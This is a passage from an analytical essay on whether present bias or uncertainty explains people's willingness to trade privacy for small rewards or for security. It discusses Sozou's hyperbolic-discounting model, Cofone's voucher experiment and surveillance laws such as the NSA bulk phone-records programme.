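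Of these studies, the one by Frik and colleagues came closest to testing time inconsistency in decisions about protecting oneself. But someone who refuses to update now and agrees to do it tonight may just be busy. Among people who put off the update, 83 percent said the moment was inconvenient, and for many of them the evening would have been better. A stricter test would count how many people put the update off again at the time they had chosen. Frik and colleagues recorded only what people said they would do, and they didn't measure β.

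The popularity of reminders only partly fits present bias. A sophisticated person, who distrusts her later self, would rather commit to a time, because a reminder is easy to dismiss. People who prefer reminders may be naive and not expect to dismiss them, or they may want to keep their options open.

*Gone in 15 seconds* (2013) reports that simple misdirections, such as a fifteen-second pause before people decide what to reveal, can mute the effect of a privacy notice. Fifteen seconds brings neither the reward nor the harm noticeably closer, so β can hardly be the cause. More probably, people have stopped thinking about the notice. If so, privacy notices may fail even with people who have no present bias.

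### From shopping to state surveillance

The shopper with the loyalty card gets the discount and pays the higher prices herself, so her β describes how she treats her own future. A legislator who votes to store everyone's call records is mostly deciding for other people, and her patience in her own affairs may be a poor guide to how she weighs theirs.

The shopper can also say no or wait until period 3, but someone with a phone can't refuse to have the state store her records or choose when it starts. She can support or oppose the law. That is a different decision from whether to install an update, and far fewer studies of present bias have examined decisions like it.

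Inertia also affects individuals' and legislatures' privacy choices differently. In Acquisti's second example, a person who does nothing stays exposed. Before a surveillance law passes, doing nothing leaves everyone's privacy as it was, so a legislature inclined to put off unpleasant work might never pass the bill. Once the law passes, the same habit helps keep it in force.

The rewards also differ. A loyalty discount is certain and its amount is printed on the receipt, while protection from an attack is uncertain and may never be visible. People in the computer security experiments also didn't have to choose between security and privacy, since two-step verification keeps thieves out and messages private, whereas a voter has to give up some privacy to get the protection the bill is meant to provide.

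Finally, Acquisti assumes in his examples that people know the risk they are taking. Carnivore was an FBI system for monitoring internet traffic, and 73 percent of participants in the 2004 survey said they didn't know what it was. More than 82 percent said the same of Total Information Awareness, another US government programme. Present bias can't explain why these participants put up with the programmes, because they had never weighed the harm.

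## Self-control or uncertainty: two explanations of the same choices

Even people who know they are giving away information often have little idea how likely this is to hurt them. Some lawyers and economists think this uncertainty can explain choices that others attribute to present bias.

### What the privacy paradox compares

Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne named the privacy paradox in 2007, several years after researchers first noticed it. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) collects many examples. In a German experiment, people bought a DVD from one of two almost identical shops. One charged a euro less but asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked only for a year of birth and a favourite colour. Nearly everyone chose the cheaper shop, although 95 percent said they were interested in protecting their personal information.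 In another study, people rated Gmail's automated scanning of email at 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness. Only about 35 percent would pay for a service without scanning, and they offered a median of $15 a year.

Some commentators conclude that people don't care much about privacy, regardless of what they tell pollsters, and that governments should regulate it less. Others reply that manipulative design and biases, including present bias, distort what people do. Solove thinks this reply defeats the first argument, but that both sides are comparing different things. Survey respondents are asked about privacy in general, whereas shoppers decide whether it is risky to give certain facts to a certain shop. The DVD shops had to obey the European Union's data protection law, so a buyer could value privacy highly and still see little danger in stating her income.

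People seem to respond to particular risks. Zeynep Tufekci found that many social media users listed their religion, politics and sexual orientation on their profiles, but men's odds of giving their phone number were three times women's. Solove attributes this difference to women avoiding unwanted attention. He also distinguishes the privacy a person wants for herself from the value she sees in everyone having it. Someone who wouldn't mind the police searching her own phone records may still object to their searching a journalist's.

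If Solove is right, people can disclose personal information for a small reward without contradicting their stated concern about privacy, so there may be no inconsistency for present bias to explain. His objection has less force against Acquisti's model, in which the same person judges the same afternoon of tedious work at two different times and changes her mind.

It is also hard to say what price people put on privacy. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, in *What is privacy worth?*, found that people were five times more likely to refuse cash for their data if they believed that it would stay private by default. In one of their experiments, people chose between a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous and a $12 card that didn't. Cofone reports that 73.3 percent chose the $12 card when it was listed first, and 57.8 percent when it was listed second. If the order of the options makes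 this much difference, a single decision to disclose data for a small payment is poor evidence of how someone discounts the future.

### Discounting an unknown risk

Suppose a firm owes someone money and may fail before it pays. She thinks it equally likely that the firm is sound, with a 2 percent chance of failing each year, or shaky, with a 50 percent chance. The firm then has a 74 percent chance of surviving the first year, so she discounts a payment due in a year by 26 percent. Its chance of surviving ten years is about 41 percent, and eleven years about 40 percent, so she discounts the eleventh year by only another 2 percent, because a firm that has lasted ten years is almost certainly sound. Her discounting is steep at first and then nearly flat, although she isn't impatient and neither kind of firm gets safer with age.

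The evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou published a general version of this argument in 1998. If someone knows the hazard rate λ and it stays constant, the chance that a promised reward survives for t years is e^(−λt), which gives exponential discounting.

Now suppose that λ is constant but she doesn't know what it is. Sozou assumed that her beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that she thinks low rates the most likely but doesn't rule out high ones:

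p(λ) = (1/k) e^(−λ/k)

To find the overall chance of survival, she multiplies the chance of survival at each possible rate by how likely she thinks that rate is, and adds up the results:

S(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ, with λ running from 0 to infinity

The two exponentials combine into e^(−λ(1/k + t)), whose integral is 1/(1/k + t). Multiplying by the 1/k in front gives

S(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting, with k in place of α. According to the review *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, averaging over uncertain hazard rates generally gives something close to a hyperbola, and Sozou's assumption gives one exactly.

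The table compares a person who knows the rate is 0.25 a year with one who is unsure of the rate and whose guesses average 0.25. The last column gives the rate, k/(1 + kt), that the second person should expect from time t on if the reward has survived until then.

| Years | Survival, rate known | Survival, rate unknown | Rate expected after surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
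| 1 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The third column matches the weights of a hyperbolic discounter with an α of 0.25, but here the weights come entirely from uncertainty. The reason is the same as with the firm. The blog post *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) gives the example of a deal that has lasted 80 months. Its hazard rate is probably low, so it will probably last to 100 months as well.

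Her choices can look like a preference reversal. Offered 100 now or 120 in a year, she takes the 100, because the 120 is worth only 96 to her. Offered 100 in five years or 120 in six, she prefers the 120, because it is worth 48 to her now and the 100 is worth 44.4.

In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), Dasgupta and Maskin object that this isn't the reversal that needs explaining. Suppose that five years pass and both offers are still open. Because they have survived, she now expects a hazard rate of only 0.11, so the 120 due in a year is worth 108 to her and she still waits, whereas a person with present bias might take the 100. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that she should be even more determined to wait than before. In this example she is exactly as determined, because the later offer is still worth about 1.08 times the earlier one (108 against 100 now, 48 against 44.4 five years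 ago).

Many experiments ask people about near and distant dates in one sitting. Sozou's argument weakens their evidence for present bias, because uncertainty could produce the same answers. But it doesn't explain why someone changes her mind about the same two payoffs as they come closer.

Dasgupta and Maskin explain the same choices by uncertainty about when a payoff will arrive. They imagine a blackbird that can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. The blackberries are more nourishing but will probably ripen later, and either crop might ripen early. At first the bird does better to watch the blackberries, partly because they might ripen early. As time passes and they don't, the chance of early ripening shrinks, which matters more for the blackberries because they are the bigger meal. Eventually the raspberries, which are nearly due, become the better choice and the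 bird switches.

The switch is not a mistake, and the bird would have been worse off if it had committed to the blackberries. Dasgupta and Maskin prove a similar result for unpleasant payoffs. Their result reproduces the behaviour of someone who plans in February to spend seven hours on her tax return on 1 April, then switches to eight hours on 15 April as the first date approaches.

Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave people and animals urges that suit the uncertain situations they usually faced, and that these urges can mislead them when dates are fixed, as with a tax deadline. On this view, uncertainty may explain where present bias came from, but someone with a tax return to file still has a self-control problem and could benefit from a commitment device.

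Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, tested Sozou's idea on 31 students in Tokyo. The students chose between an imaginary 1,000 yen later and smaller sums now, with delays of between a week and 25 years, and then estimated their chances of getting the delayed money. Their confidence fell hyperbolically as the delay grew, as Sozou had assumed, and those whose confidence fell faster also discounted delayed money more. But the students who discounted uncertain payments most didn't reliably discount delayed ones most. Takahashi and his colleagues concluded that caution about risk doesn't account for discounting, although a test on so few students could easily have missed a modest link.

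### When the uncertain event is a harm

In Sozou's model, the uncertain event destroys a reward. With privacy, the uncertain event may be the harm itself, such as a theft of the stored records. The same formula then gives the chance that the harm has not happened yet. The chance that it has happened by year t is

1 − 1/(1 + kt) = kt/(1 + kt)

If k is 0.25, the estimated chance of harm is 20 percent within a year and 71 percent within ten. Someone who knew the rate was 0.25 would put the ten-year chance at 92 percent. Not knowing the rate somewhat lowers the estimated chance of harm over a long period, but 71 percent is still too high to disregard.

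If ten years pass without a theft, she should expect a chance of less than 7 percent the next year. Cofone describes people who reason that if nothing bad has happened yet, perhaps nothing will. In this model they are right to think so, as long as they would have noticed the harm and the hazard rate is constant. State surveillance may meet neither condition. A woman whose former partner looks her up in a police database may never find out. A new government could start misusing records that its predecessor left alone, so ten years without known misuse under one government are weak evidence about the next.

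Sozou's original formula does apply to a harm with a known date that something might still prevent. In the bill to store everyone's call records, the gain was 100 this year and the harm was 200 in ten years. Suppose the state may destroy the records before then, at an unknown rate that a legislator guesses to be 0.25 a year on average. She then counts the harm as only 57, so she votes for the bill without any impatience or present bias.

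Cofone makes the stronger claim that people give a harm much less weight when its likelihood or severity is unclear. That claim doesn't follow from Sozou's formula. A person who can't estimate a risk might instead assume the worst and refuse to disclose anything.

### Paying to commit and paying to wait

The two explanations predict that people will pay for different things, and Cofone's experiment uses this difference. A sophisticated person with present bias should be willing to pay for a commitment device, which here means making her choice in advance. A person who is unsure of the risk and expects to learn more about it should be willing to pay to choose later.

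The survey company Qualtrics recruited 357 people in the United States for a short questionnaire about buying coffee. Cofone left out the word "privacy" to avoid prompting participants to think about it. At the end, they could have a $7 Starbucks voucher if they let him publish their name and favourite drink on a promotional website, or a $5 voucher if they didn't. They could choose immediately or wait for an email a week later with more details about the website. All the vouchers were due a week after that email, so choosing immediately didn't get anyone a voucher sooner.

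Cofone randomly varied the price of waiting. One group could wait for free, another would lose a dollar from whichever voucher they chose if they waited, and a third would lose a dollar if they chose immediately.

| Group | Privacy voucher now | Disclosure voucher now | Choose later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting is free (119 people) | 25.2% | 52.9% | 21.8% |
| Waiting costs $1 (118) | 20.3% | 65.3% | 14.4% |
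| Choosing now costs $1 (120) | 10.0% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

Cofone treats the 14.4 percent who paid a dollar to wait as buying flexibility, and the 10 percent who immediately took the smaller privacy voucher as paying to commit. He gives more weight to how much the choices in the other groups differed from those in the first group. Charging for waiting reduced the share who waited by 7.4 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.14). Charging for an immediate choice raised that share by 39 points and cut the share who locked in privacy by 60 percent, and neither change is likely to be chance. He concludes that uncertainty is the main cause, though not necessarily the only one, of any discounting of future privacy.

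### What the vouchers can and cannot distinguish

The two shifts are hard to compare because only 21.8 percent waited when neither choice carried a charge. Charging for waiting could have lowered that share by at most 21.8 points, but charging for an immediate choice could have raised it by as much as 78. Cofone also compares ratios. The charge for an immediate choice raised the share who waited to 2.78 times its original level, and the charge for waiting cut it to about 0.65 times. He points out that the first ratio is over four times the second. But the first ratio would also be four times the second if one charge had doubled the share and the other had halved it, even though those effects would be equally strong.

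The large shift also has a simpler explanation. The third group saw offers of $4 and $6, with a note that the vouchers would increase to $5 and $7 if they waited. People who had no preference about when to decide would wait for the extra dollar, just as they would choose immediately if waiting cost them a dollar. Most of the 60.8 percent may simply have wanted the extra dollar.

When waiting was free and would bring more information, 78 percent still chose immediately. Cofone estimates that 39 percent of people valued waiting at between minus one dollar and zero, so they would wait only if paid. He attributes this to the nuisance of waiting. People may want to get the choice over with, and have no reason to wait unless they expect the details to change their minds. If waiting bothered them as much as losing a dollar would, many would have valued flexibility itself. But he says the size of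 the nuisance is difficult to estimate, and without it the experiment can't show that they did.

In the third group, 29.2 percent gave up a dollar to take the disclosure voucher immediately. They can't have been protecting themselves from a temptation to disclose, because they chose to disclose. They may have wanted to be finished, or they may not have noticed the better offer. Some of the 12 people who took the privacy voucher immediately may have had the same reasons, so fewer than 10 percent may have been paying to commit.

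This supports Cofone's doubts about present bias. So does the effect of charging for an immediate choice, which cut the share of people taking the privacy voucher by 60 percent but the share taking the disclosure voucher by only 45 percent. If people had been anxious to lock in their privacy, the share taking the privacy voucher should have fallen less.

The direct comparison is between 17 people (14.4 percent) and 12 people (10 percent). A difference this large would occur by chance about three times in ten. Cofone acknowledges that the numbers are small and that more data might clarify the relationship.

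People could be present-biased even if they showed no interest in commitment. Cofone accepts that naive people would be unlikely to pay for either commitment or flexibility, because they don't see the problem that either would solve. Partly naive people, like the participants in the experiment by Cerrone and colleagues, might also not pay a dollar to protect a choice between vouchers worth $5 and $7.

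The timing of the vouchers is a more serious difficulty. Cofone reasons that people with present bias would fear giving in when the payment was close. But the vouchers were due a week after the email, so the later choice didn't bring an immediate reward either. If the present lasts only hours, as the experiments with tedious work suggest, β would reduce the value of both vouchers equally on both occasions. Even a strongly present-biased and fully sophisticated person would then have faced no temptation, and so would have had no reason to pay for protection against it.

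The experiment was also a weak test of uncertainty. Cofone chose harmless information and told participants that he wouldn't publish their age, gender, ethnicity or postcode, because he wanted to measure how much they valued privacy for its own sake, without any fear of consequences. The email added only that the website would list names and drinks and had no direct link to a company's site. People may have been curious about this, but that is very different from not knowing whether someone will misuse their records in ten years.

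It is also not entirely clear which amounts participants saw. In the materials that Cofone reproduces, the opening of the survey and the later email to the first group both give the gift card's value as $6 or $9, although the choice was between $5 and $7.

Cofone has other evidence for his view. Consumer groups complain that companies hide what they do with data, and people are often surprised or annoyed to learn how advertisers use it. Unlike dieters and smokers, social media users don't usually promise themselves they'll stop and then fail. When shops display their privacy practices clearly, some people pay more to buy from the better ones. Cofone argues that people who are giving in to temptation already know the risks, so new information shouldn't change their behaviour.

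The complaints suggest that people lack information, but they are also consistent with present bias. Naive people don't complain about their self-control because they don't recognize the problem, and people with present bias can still respond to news. In Acquisti's model, someone with a β of one half refuses to spend 60 units of effort to prevent a harm of 100, because she counts the harm as 50. If she learns that the harm is 150, she counts it as 75 and does the work.

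Cofone also accepts that people may feel tempted to use an app that then collects their data. In most privacy decisions, the immediate reward is the service itself. His experiment left that reward out, so its result may not apply to those decisions.

A better test would offer people something they could enjoy at once, ask for their choice a week ahead and again on the day, and give them no new information in between. A change in the risk would then be an unlikely explanation for a switch to disclosure. The experimenter could also offer to make the first choice binding, free of charge, and record who accepted.

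### Commitment, information and the chance to revise

The two explanations call for different remedies. If people disclose too much because they can't resist an immediate reward, a cooling-off period, a way to commit in advance, or default settings that protect privacy could help. Cofone argues that if they disclose because they can't judge the risk, they need better information and the power to change their minds.

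Cofone wants firms to tell people what can be inferred from their data, where the data goes next and how this may affect them, and to update them when any of this changes. He also defends the right to be forgotten, which lets people in the European Union ask an organisation to erase their data in some circumstances. In 2014, the European Court of Justice ruled that people could ask Google to remove search results about them that were inadequate, irrelevant or out of date. Cofone values this right because it lets people who later learn more partly undo a disclosure that would otherwise be permanent.

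The wrong remedy could make things worse. A binding choice does harm if useful information arrives the next day. But letting people revise their choices may do little for a naive person with present bias, who may put off asking a company to erase her data just as she put off the encryption. If she is uncertain as well as present-biased, she needs both the information and something that gets her to act on it.

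Solove doubts that individuals can manage their privacy well under either approach. Even a perfectly rational person could not learn how thousands of organisations will combine and analyse her data over the years. Cofone cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy she encounters would take 201 hours a year. Solove would therefore rely less on people's choices and regulate directly how organisations use, keep and pass on data.

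Individuals can't opt out of a law that stores everyone's call records, so a remedy for either poor self-control or uncertainty has to work through the legislature. Legislators who expect to act rashly after an attack could limit in advance what they can pass. If instead they don't know what a surveillance power will do, they need reports on how officials have used it and a real opportunity to change the law.

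## Delay and the other differences between security gains and privacy costs

One reason for limiting in advance what a legislature can do after an attack is the suspicion that its members will be short-sighted when the time comes. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A surveillance measure makes people safer at once.
2. It costs them privacy later.
3. People give too much weight to whatever happens at once.
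4. Societies therefore give up too much privacy for security.

In *Judging Myopia in Hindsight*, Margulies (2010) applies similar reasoning to American counter-terrorism. He cites Laibson's work on present bias and argues that officials in a crisis order quick fixes, such as mass detentions, that have troubling long-term consequences. He finds the same worry in James Madison, who wrote that remote considerations would rarely prevail over a party's "immediate interest".

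But Margulies also worries about hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once the outcome is known, that anyone could have predicted it. Someone who reviews a detention programme years later may know that no second attack came, but the officials who ordered it did not. A measure that looks like a poor trade-off in retrospect may therefore have been reasonable at the time.

### How much present bias can change

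Suppose a surveillance programme brings a security gain of 10 on the day it starts and a privacy cost of 1.5 in each of the next ten years. With no ordinary discounting (δ = 1), the costs add up to 15, and someone without present bias rejects the programme because it leaves her 5 worse off. Someone with a β of 0.5 counts the costs as 7.5 and adopts it for an apparent net gain of 2.5. If the programme were to start next year instead, she would also halve the gain, to 5, and reject it.

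| β | Net value if it starts today | Net value if it starts in a year | Highest total cost she would accept for a gain of 10 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | −3.5 | −4.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.75 | −1.25 | −3.75 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 | 20 |

A β of 0.9, which is typical of the experiments with tedious work, does not change the decision. Under O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1/β rule, a bias of that size can change the choice only if the costs exceed the gain by no more than about 11 percent. A critic who thinks a programme does twice as much harm as good therefore can't blame its adoption on a bias that small.

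The damage is also limited. If a legislature has a β of 0.9, the costs of such programmes will exceed their gains by at most 1.1 for every 10 gained, however many it adopts. It could lose more through a separate mistake, delaying the repeal of a bad programme.

Ordinary discounting can matter much more than present bias when the harm is far away. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year (a δ of about 0.952), a harm 30 years off has only 23 percent of its full weight. Adding a β of 0.9 lowers this to 21 percent. The 5 percent rate reduces the weight of a harm more than that β does if the harm is more than about two years away, and more than a β of 0.5 does after about 14 years. When people disregard a harm that is decades away, the reason is therefore more likely to be ordinary impatience than present bias. In the example, a discount rate of just over 8 percent would be enough for someone with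 no present bias to adopt the programme, whether it started today or next year.

Governments also discount future costs and benefits, normally at a constant rate. Axtell and McRae (2006), in *Changing How We Discount to Make Public Policy More Responsive*, argue that governments should switch to hyperbolic discounting for many benefits, because that is how people weigh the future. The effect on privacy would depend on when the harm would occur. Under the hyperbolic formula with an α of 0.1, a harm ten years away would have 50 percent of its full weight, compared with 61 percent at a constant 5 percent rate. A harm fifty years away would have 17 percent instead of 9 percent. An agency that discounted this way would also be prone to preference reversals.

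### Two harms on the same date

Privacy costs often differ from security gains in more than their timing. They may be less certain, harder to picture, or harder to undo. They may also build up gradually, be spread thinly across many people, or fall on someone else. Any of these differences could lead people to accept a loss of privacy they would otherwise refuse. One way to separate their effects from the effect of delay is to compare two harms that differ in one of these ways but occur on the same date.

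Privacy costs are often uncertain as well as delayed. Under one hypothetical law, everybody would pay £20 in ten years' time. Under another, thieves would steal some records in the same year, and one person in fifty would lose £1,000. The average loss and the date are the same, so delay couldn't explain why voters objected only to the first law. For most privacy harms, nobody knows the odds. Baddeley (2010), in *Security*, distinguishes risks that people can calculate, as in a lottery, from uncertainty that they can't quantify. She points out that people who reveal information online have to guess how likely it is that someone will use it against them. A third law, under which nobody could say how many people would lose the £1,000, would test whether this kind of uncertainty matters more to voters than known odds. Cofone's account of the privacy paradox suggests that it does.

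Vividness can change what people will pay even if neither the event nor its date changes. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, cite a study in which people would pay more for flight insurance against losses from "terrorism" than for insurance against losses from all causes. The second policy covers terrorism too, so it can't be worth less. Zeckhauser and Sunstein think the word "terrorism" calls up images of disaster, or outrage, which crowd out thoughts about probability.

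Privacy harms seldom come with such a picture, but people don't necessarily ignore them. In *Security, At What Cost?* (2010), the research organisation RAND asked people to choose between imagined ways of applying for a British passport, travelling by rail and attending the opening of the Olympic Games, and worked out from their choices what each feature was worth to them. RAND calls the sharing of passport data "relatively abstract and distant" compared with security checks at a station. Yet people would accept it only if their passports cost £16 less when other government departments saw the data, £23 less when other European countries did and £30 less when private companies did.

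At the station, people seemed to care more about what they could see and feel. They were comfortable with cameras that detect faces and preferred a scanner to a pat-down and bag search. RAND notes that the scanner may be the greater threat to privacy, because staff can record the images and pass them on. Vividness could explain the preference, but so could present bias, since the pat-down is unpleasant immediately and any misuse of the images would come later. A fairer test would compare the scanner with a search that was just as quick and painless but left no record.

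People who consider accumulating harms one at a time can underestimate the total. Suppose that five agencies each want to open a database on the same day. Each database provides a gain of 3 and, on its own, causes a harm of 2. But any two together let an official work out things that neither reveals alone, so each pair adds a harm of 1. A legislator who considers the databases separately sees a net gain of 1 each time and approves all five. Five databases make ten pairs, so the total harm is 20 and the total gain is only 15. This mistake doesn't depend on delay, because she would make it even if all the harm came the next day.

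How widely a cost is spread affects who will fight it. A company that would lose £50 million under a law will send lawyers to the committee hearing, but if 50 million people would each lose £1 on the same day instead, perhaps nobody will turn up.

People also accept a burden more easily when it falls on somebody else. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2003), in *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks*, surveyed people about singling out some airport passengers for screening. Support rose when this would save the other passengers a substantial delay. Nonwhite respondents were more reluctant than white respondents, perhaps because they expected to be the ones singled out. Present bias can hardly explain this difference, because the time saved and the indignity are both immediate.

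Finally, two thefts on the same day next year could matter for different lengths of time. People can change stolen passwords that evening, but they can't change stolen fingerprints. RAND's respondents would nonetheless have paid £7 for a passport that required a photograph and a fingerprint, though they wanted £19 off if it required a photograph and DNA. They may have thought fingerprints would protect them against fraud, or they may not have considered how long a theft would matter.

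Laws can be hard to undo as well. According to the Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking*, changes that American governments make in a hurry often last for years or decades. If the legislature in the earlier example could end its programme after three years, the privacy costs would total 4.5, rather than 15, and the programme would be worth having. The first three years are the same either way, so a legislator who assumes that a later vote will end the programme may be wrong about politics without being present-biased.

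### Fear, availability and neglected probabilities

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Sunstein (2002) notes in *Probability Neglect* that the proportion of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake, then falls steadily as their memories fade. People can easily remember a terrorist attack, but they usually have no comparable example of phone records being misused, especially if the victims never find out.

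Probability neglect, the main subject of Sunstein's essay, is different from relying on availability, which can lead people to overestimate the chance of an attack. When an outcome arouses strong emotions, people concentrate on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. They may know that the chance of an attack is tiny and still behave as though it were large.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee that shows the effect. Participants said what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of getting a painful but not dangerous electric shock. The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. For the shock, the figures were $7 and $10, an increase of less than half for a risk 99 times as likely.

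Zeckhauser and Sunstein ran a similar test with 67 Harvard law students, who said what they would pay to eliminate a risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. When the question simply mentioned cancer, the average was $59 for a risk of one in a million and $241 for a risk ten times as large. When it described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the averages were $212 and $250. The description more than tripled what the students would pay to avoid the smaller risk and almost removed the effect of probability. Each group had only 13 to 20 students.

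They also ran an experiment that varied delay. Seventy students named the payment they would need to accept an electric shock that would come either immediately after class or after a class a year later. The shock was either certain or had a 1 percent chance of happening. The table gives the median payment students named in each group.

| Chance of a shock | Today | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $50 | $100 |
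| 1 percent | $50 | $50 |

Zeckhauser and Sunstein predicted that a year of dread would make the later shock worse. They found no reliable difference between the earlier and later shocks, or between a certain shock and a very unlikely one. The students thus showed probability neglect but did not discount the delayed harm.

This is some evidence that fear affects such choices more than delay does, but the experiment could easily have missed present bias. A β of 0.9 would lower the price students asked for next year's shock by only about a tenth, a difference too small to detect in groups of 12 to 23 students, a few of whom asked for huge sums. And if the students expected to receive the money along with the shock, the delay would have postponed both, so even a strongly present-biased student would have had no reason to change her price.

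Sunstein (2004) uses availability and probability neglect in *Fear and Liberty* to explain how public fear leads to unjustified restrictions on civil liberties. Sunstein (2003) adds in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* that terrorists seem to understand probability neglect and take advantage of it. Neither availability nor probability neglect requires the costs to come later.

Fear and present bias would produce different votes on the programme that gains 10 and costs 15. Suppose fear makes the gain look like 20 to a voter without present bias. She sees a net benefit of 5 and supports the programme whether it starts today or next year. A calm voter with a β of 0.5 supports it only if it starts today. If the legislature does nothing and asks both of them again a year later, the frightened voter may have calmed down, in which case she will oppose the programme, while the present-biased voter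 will still want it to start that day. Fear may also take time to affect opinion, or need encouragement from politicians. According to *Wait and see*, people moved towards restrictive policies only some time after an attack.

Emotion can also work in favour of privacy. *Libertarian Panics* (Vermeule, 2005) argues that the same biases and social pressures can persuade the public that justified security measures are an attack on its freedom. Vermeule suggests that Americans were in such a panic after 2001, over legal changes he considers small. Whether he is right depends on whether the measures were justified, which the psychology can't settle. He also says that diagnosing a security panic can be a symptom of a libertarian one, which a critic of surveillance would find hard to disprove. But his general point is sound. A leaked file about a named person may frighten people far more than an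 abstract warning about data, even if the chance of another leak has not changed.

### What actually comes at once

The first premise, that a surveillance measure makes people safer at once, is doubtful. Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, compares three laws that followed terrorist attacks. Congress authorised military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but took about six weeks to pass the Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers of search and surveillance. After the London bombings of July 2005, Parliament did not pass its Terrorism Act until early 2006. Once a law is in force, officials may still need to build a system and train people to use it, and there may be no plot for them to detect for years.

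If the present lasts only hours, almost all of the extra safety is still in the future when legislators vote. A legislator with a β of 0.5 therefore rejects the programme, just as she would if it started next year.

She might still vote for it if part of the gain is immediate. With a β of 0.5, at least 5 of the 10 would have to come on the day of the vote to offset the later costs. If only 3 came that day, the remaining 7 would count as 3.5, for a total gain of 6.5 against costs of 7.5. With a β of 0.9, she would vote no even if the whole gain were immediate.

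Security measures can reassure people immediately. Zeckhauser and Sunstein give the example of police on horseback at night, who may catch fewer criminals than patrol cars but calm people more with the sound of hooves. RAND found that people would pay an extra 54 to 62 pence on a £40 Olympic ticket for specialised security staff, such as uniformed or armed police, although they thought these staff less effective than other measures.

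Relief from fear is a real benefit, so it isn't necessarily a mistake to give something up for it. A writer for the Cato Institute calls security that mainly comforts people the "fake it" option, and considers it dishonest and patronising but possibly right if attempts to correct exaggerated fears fail. Security measures meant to comfort people can also increase their fear. Zeckhauser and Sunstein suspect that a police officer posted at the door of a college building to prevent shootings may remind students of a danger they had forgotten. A surveillance programme can reassure only people who know that it exists, so reassurance can't explain why a government would adopt one in secret.

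Officials can also get credit for a measure on the day they vote for it, whether or not it works. Zeckhauser and Sunstein expect officials to overreact more often when they can claim such credit or would be blamed for doing nothing. Blackman (2013) quotes President Obama describing that blame at a news conference about surveillance. Obama said that if something slips, reporters ask the next day, "why didn't you catch that".

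But "the next day" means the day after an attack, not the day after the decision. An official deciding whether to end a programme faces blame that is as distant and uncertain as the attack itself. β would reduce the weight of that blame, so a present-biased official should worry about it less than one without present bias. If officials still fear the blame intensely, probability neglect or the size of the penalty is a better explanation.

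### Too little security

Present bias can also leave people less safe. Suppose that strengthening a power grid against sabotage would cost 10 today and prevent 1.5 of harm in each of the next ten years. A legislator without present bias approves the work for a net gain of 5. One with a β of 0.5 counts the benefits as 7.5 and refuses, although she would agree now to do the same work next year. If she is naive about her bias, she can postpone it every year and leave the grid unprotected. Surveillance programmes also need money and staff before they can prevent anything, so present bias could stop a legislature from adopting a useful one.

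People neglect security for other reasons too. The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* attributes complacency about serious dangers to unrealistic optimism, a lack of memorable examples and a reluctance to think about unpleasant things, and warns that this complacency can spread through a group. Baddeley adds that computer security is partly a public good, so a person gains little by protecting herself when everyone else on the network has already deterred the fraudsters.

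Earthquake insurance helps separate these reasons from present bias. A buyer pays the premium before any benefit arrives, whether the last earthquake was a month ago or ten years ago. β therefore doesn't explain why she would buy a policy just after an earthquake and let it lapse later, but availability does.

Vermeule denies that emergencies systematically lead legislatures to grant the executive too much power. He accepts that governments usually gain powers after an attack, but argues that urgency, fear and solidarity also help their opponents, so the increase may be too small. In all three of his cases the government got less than it wanted. The White House asked Congress for authority to use force against any future terrorism or aggression, but Congress limited it to those responsible for the September attacks and anyone who had harboured them. The first draft of the Patriot Act let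 the attorney general detain foreigners indefinitely without judicial review, but the final version allowed seven days' detention and gave detainees a right to judicial review. In Britain, the government tried to raise the limit on holding terrorism suspects from 14 to 90 days, and lost the vote.

These cases show that legislators can still bargain in a crisis, but they don't show that legislators granted too little. As Vermeule acknowledges, the requests were partly opening bids, and a government that expects its request to be cut will ask for more than it wants.

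The same bias can harm both privacy and security. When a legislature creates a database of call records, it can announce the new power that day, but protecting the records from theft takes money and tedious work now to prevent a loss that may be years away. Present-biased legislators might therefore reject the database if they would get no immediate credit for it, or approve it without protecting it adequately.

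## When the gains and costs of surveillance have arrived

For more than a decade, the United States kept a database much like the one in the example. In late 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk on the president's authority. From May 2006 it did so under orders from a secret court, which relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The public learned about the programme only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, leaked documents to journalists.

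### What the phone records achieved

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined classified files on the programme and published its findings in January 2014. In *Statement of David Medine*, its chairman, Medine (2014), summarised them for Congress. The board had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. It knew of no case in which they had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot or stop an attack. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who wasn't planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

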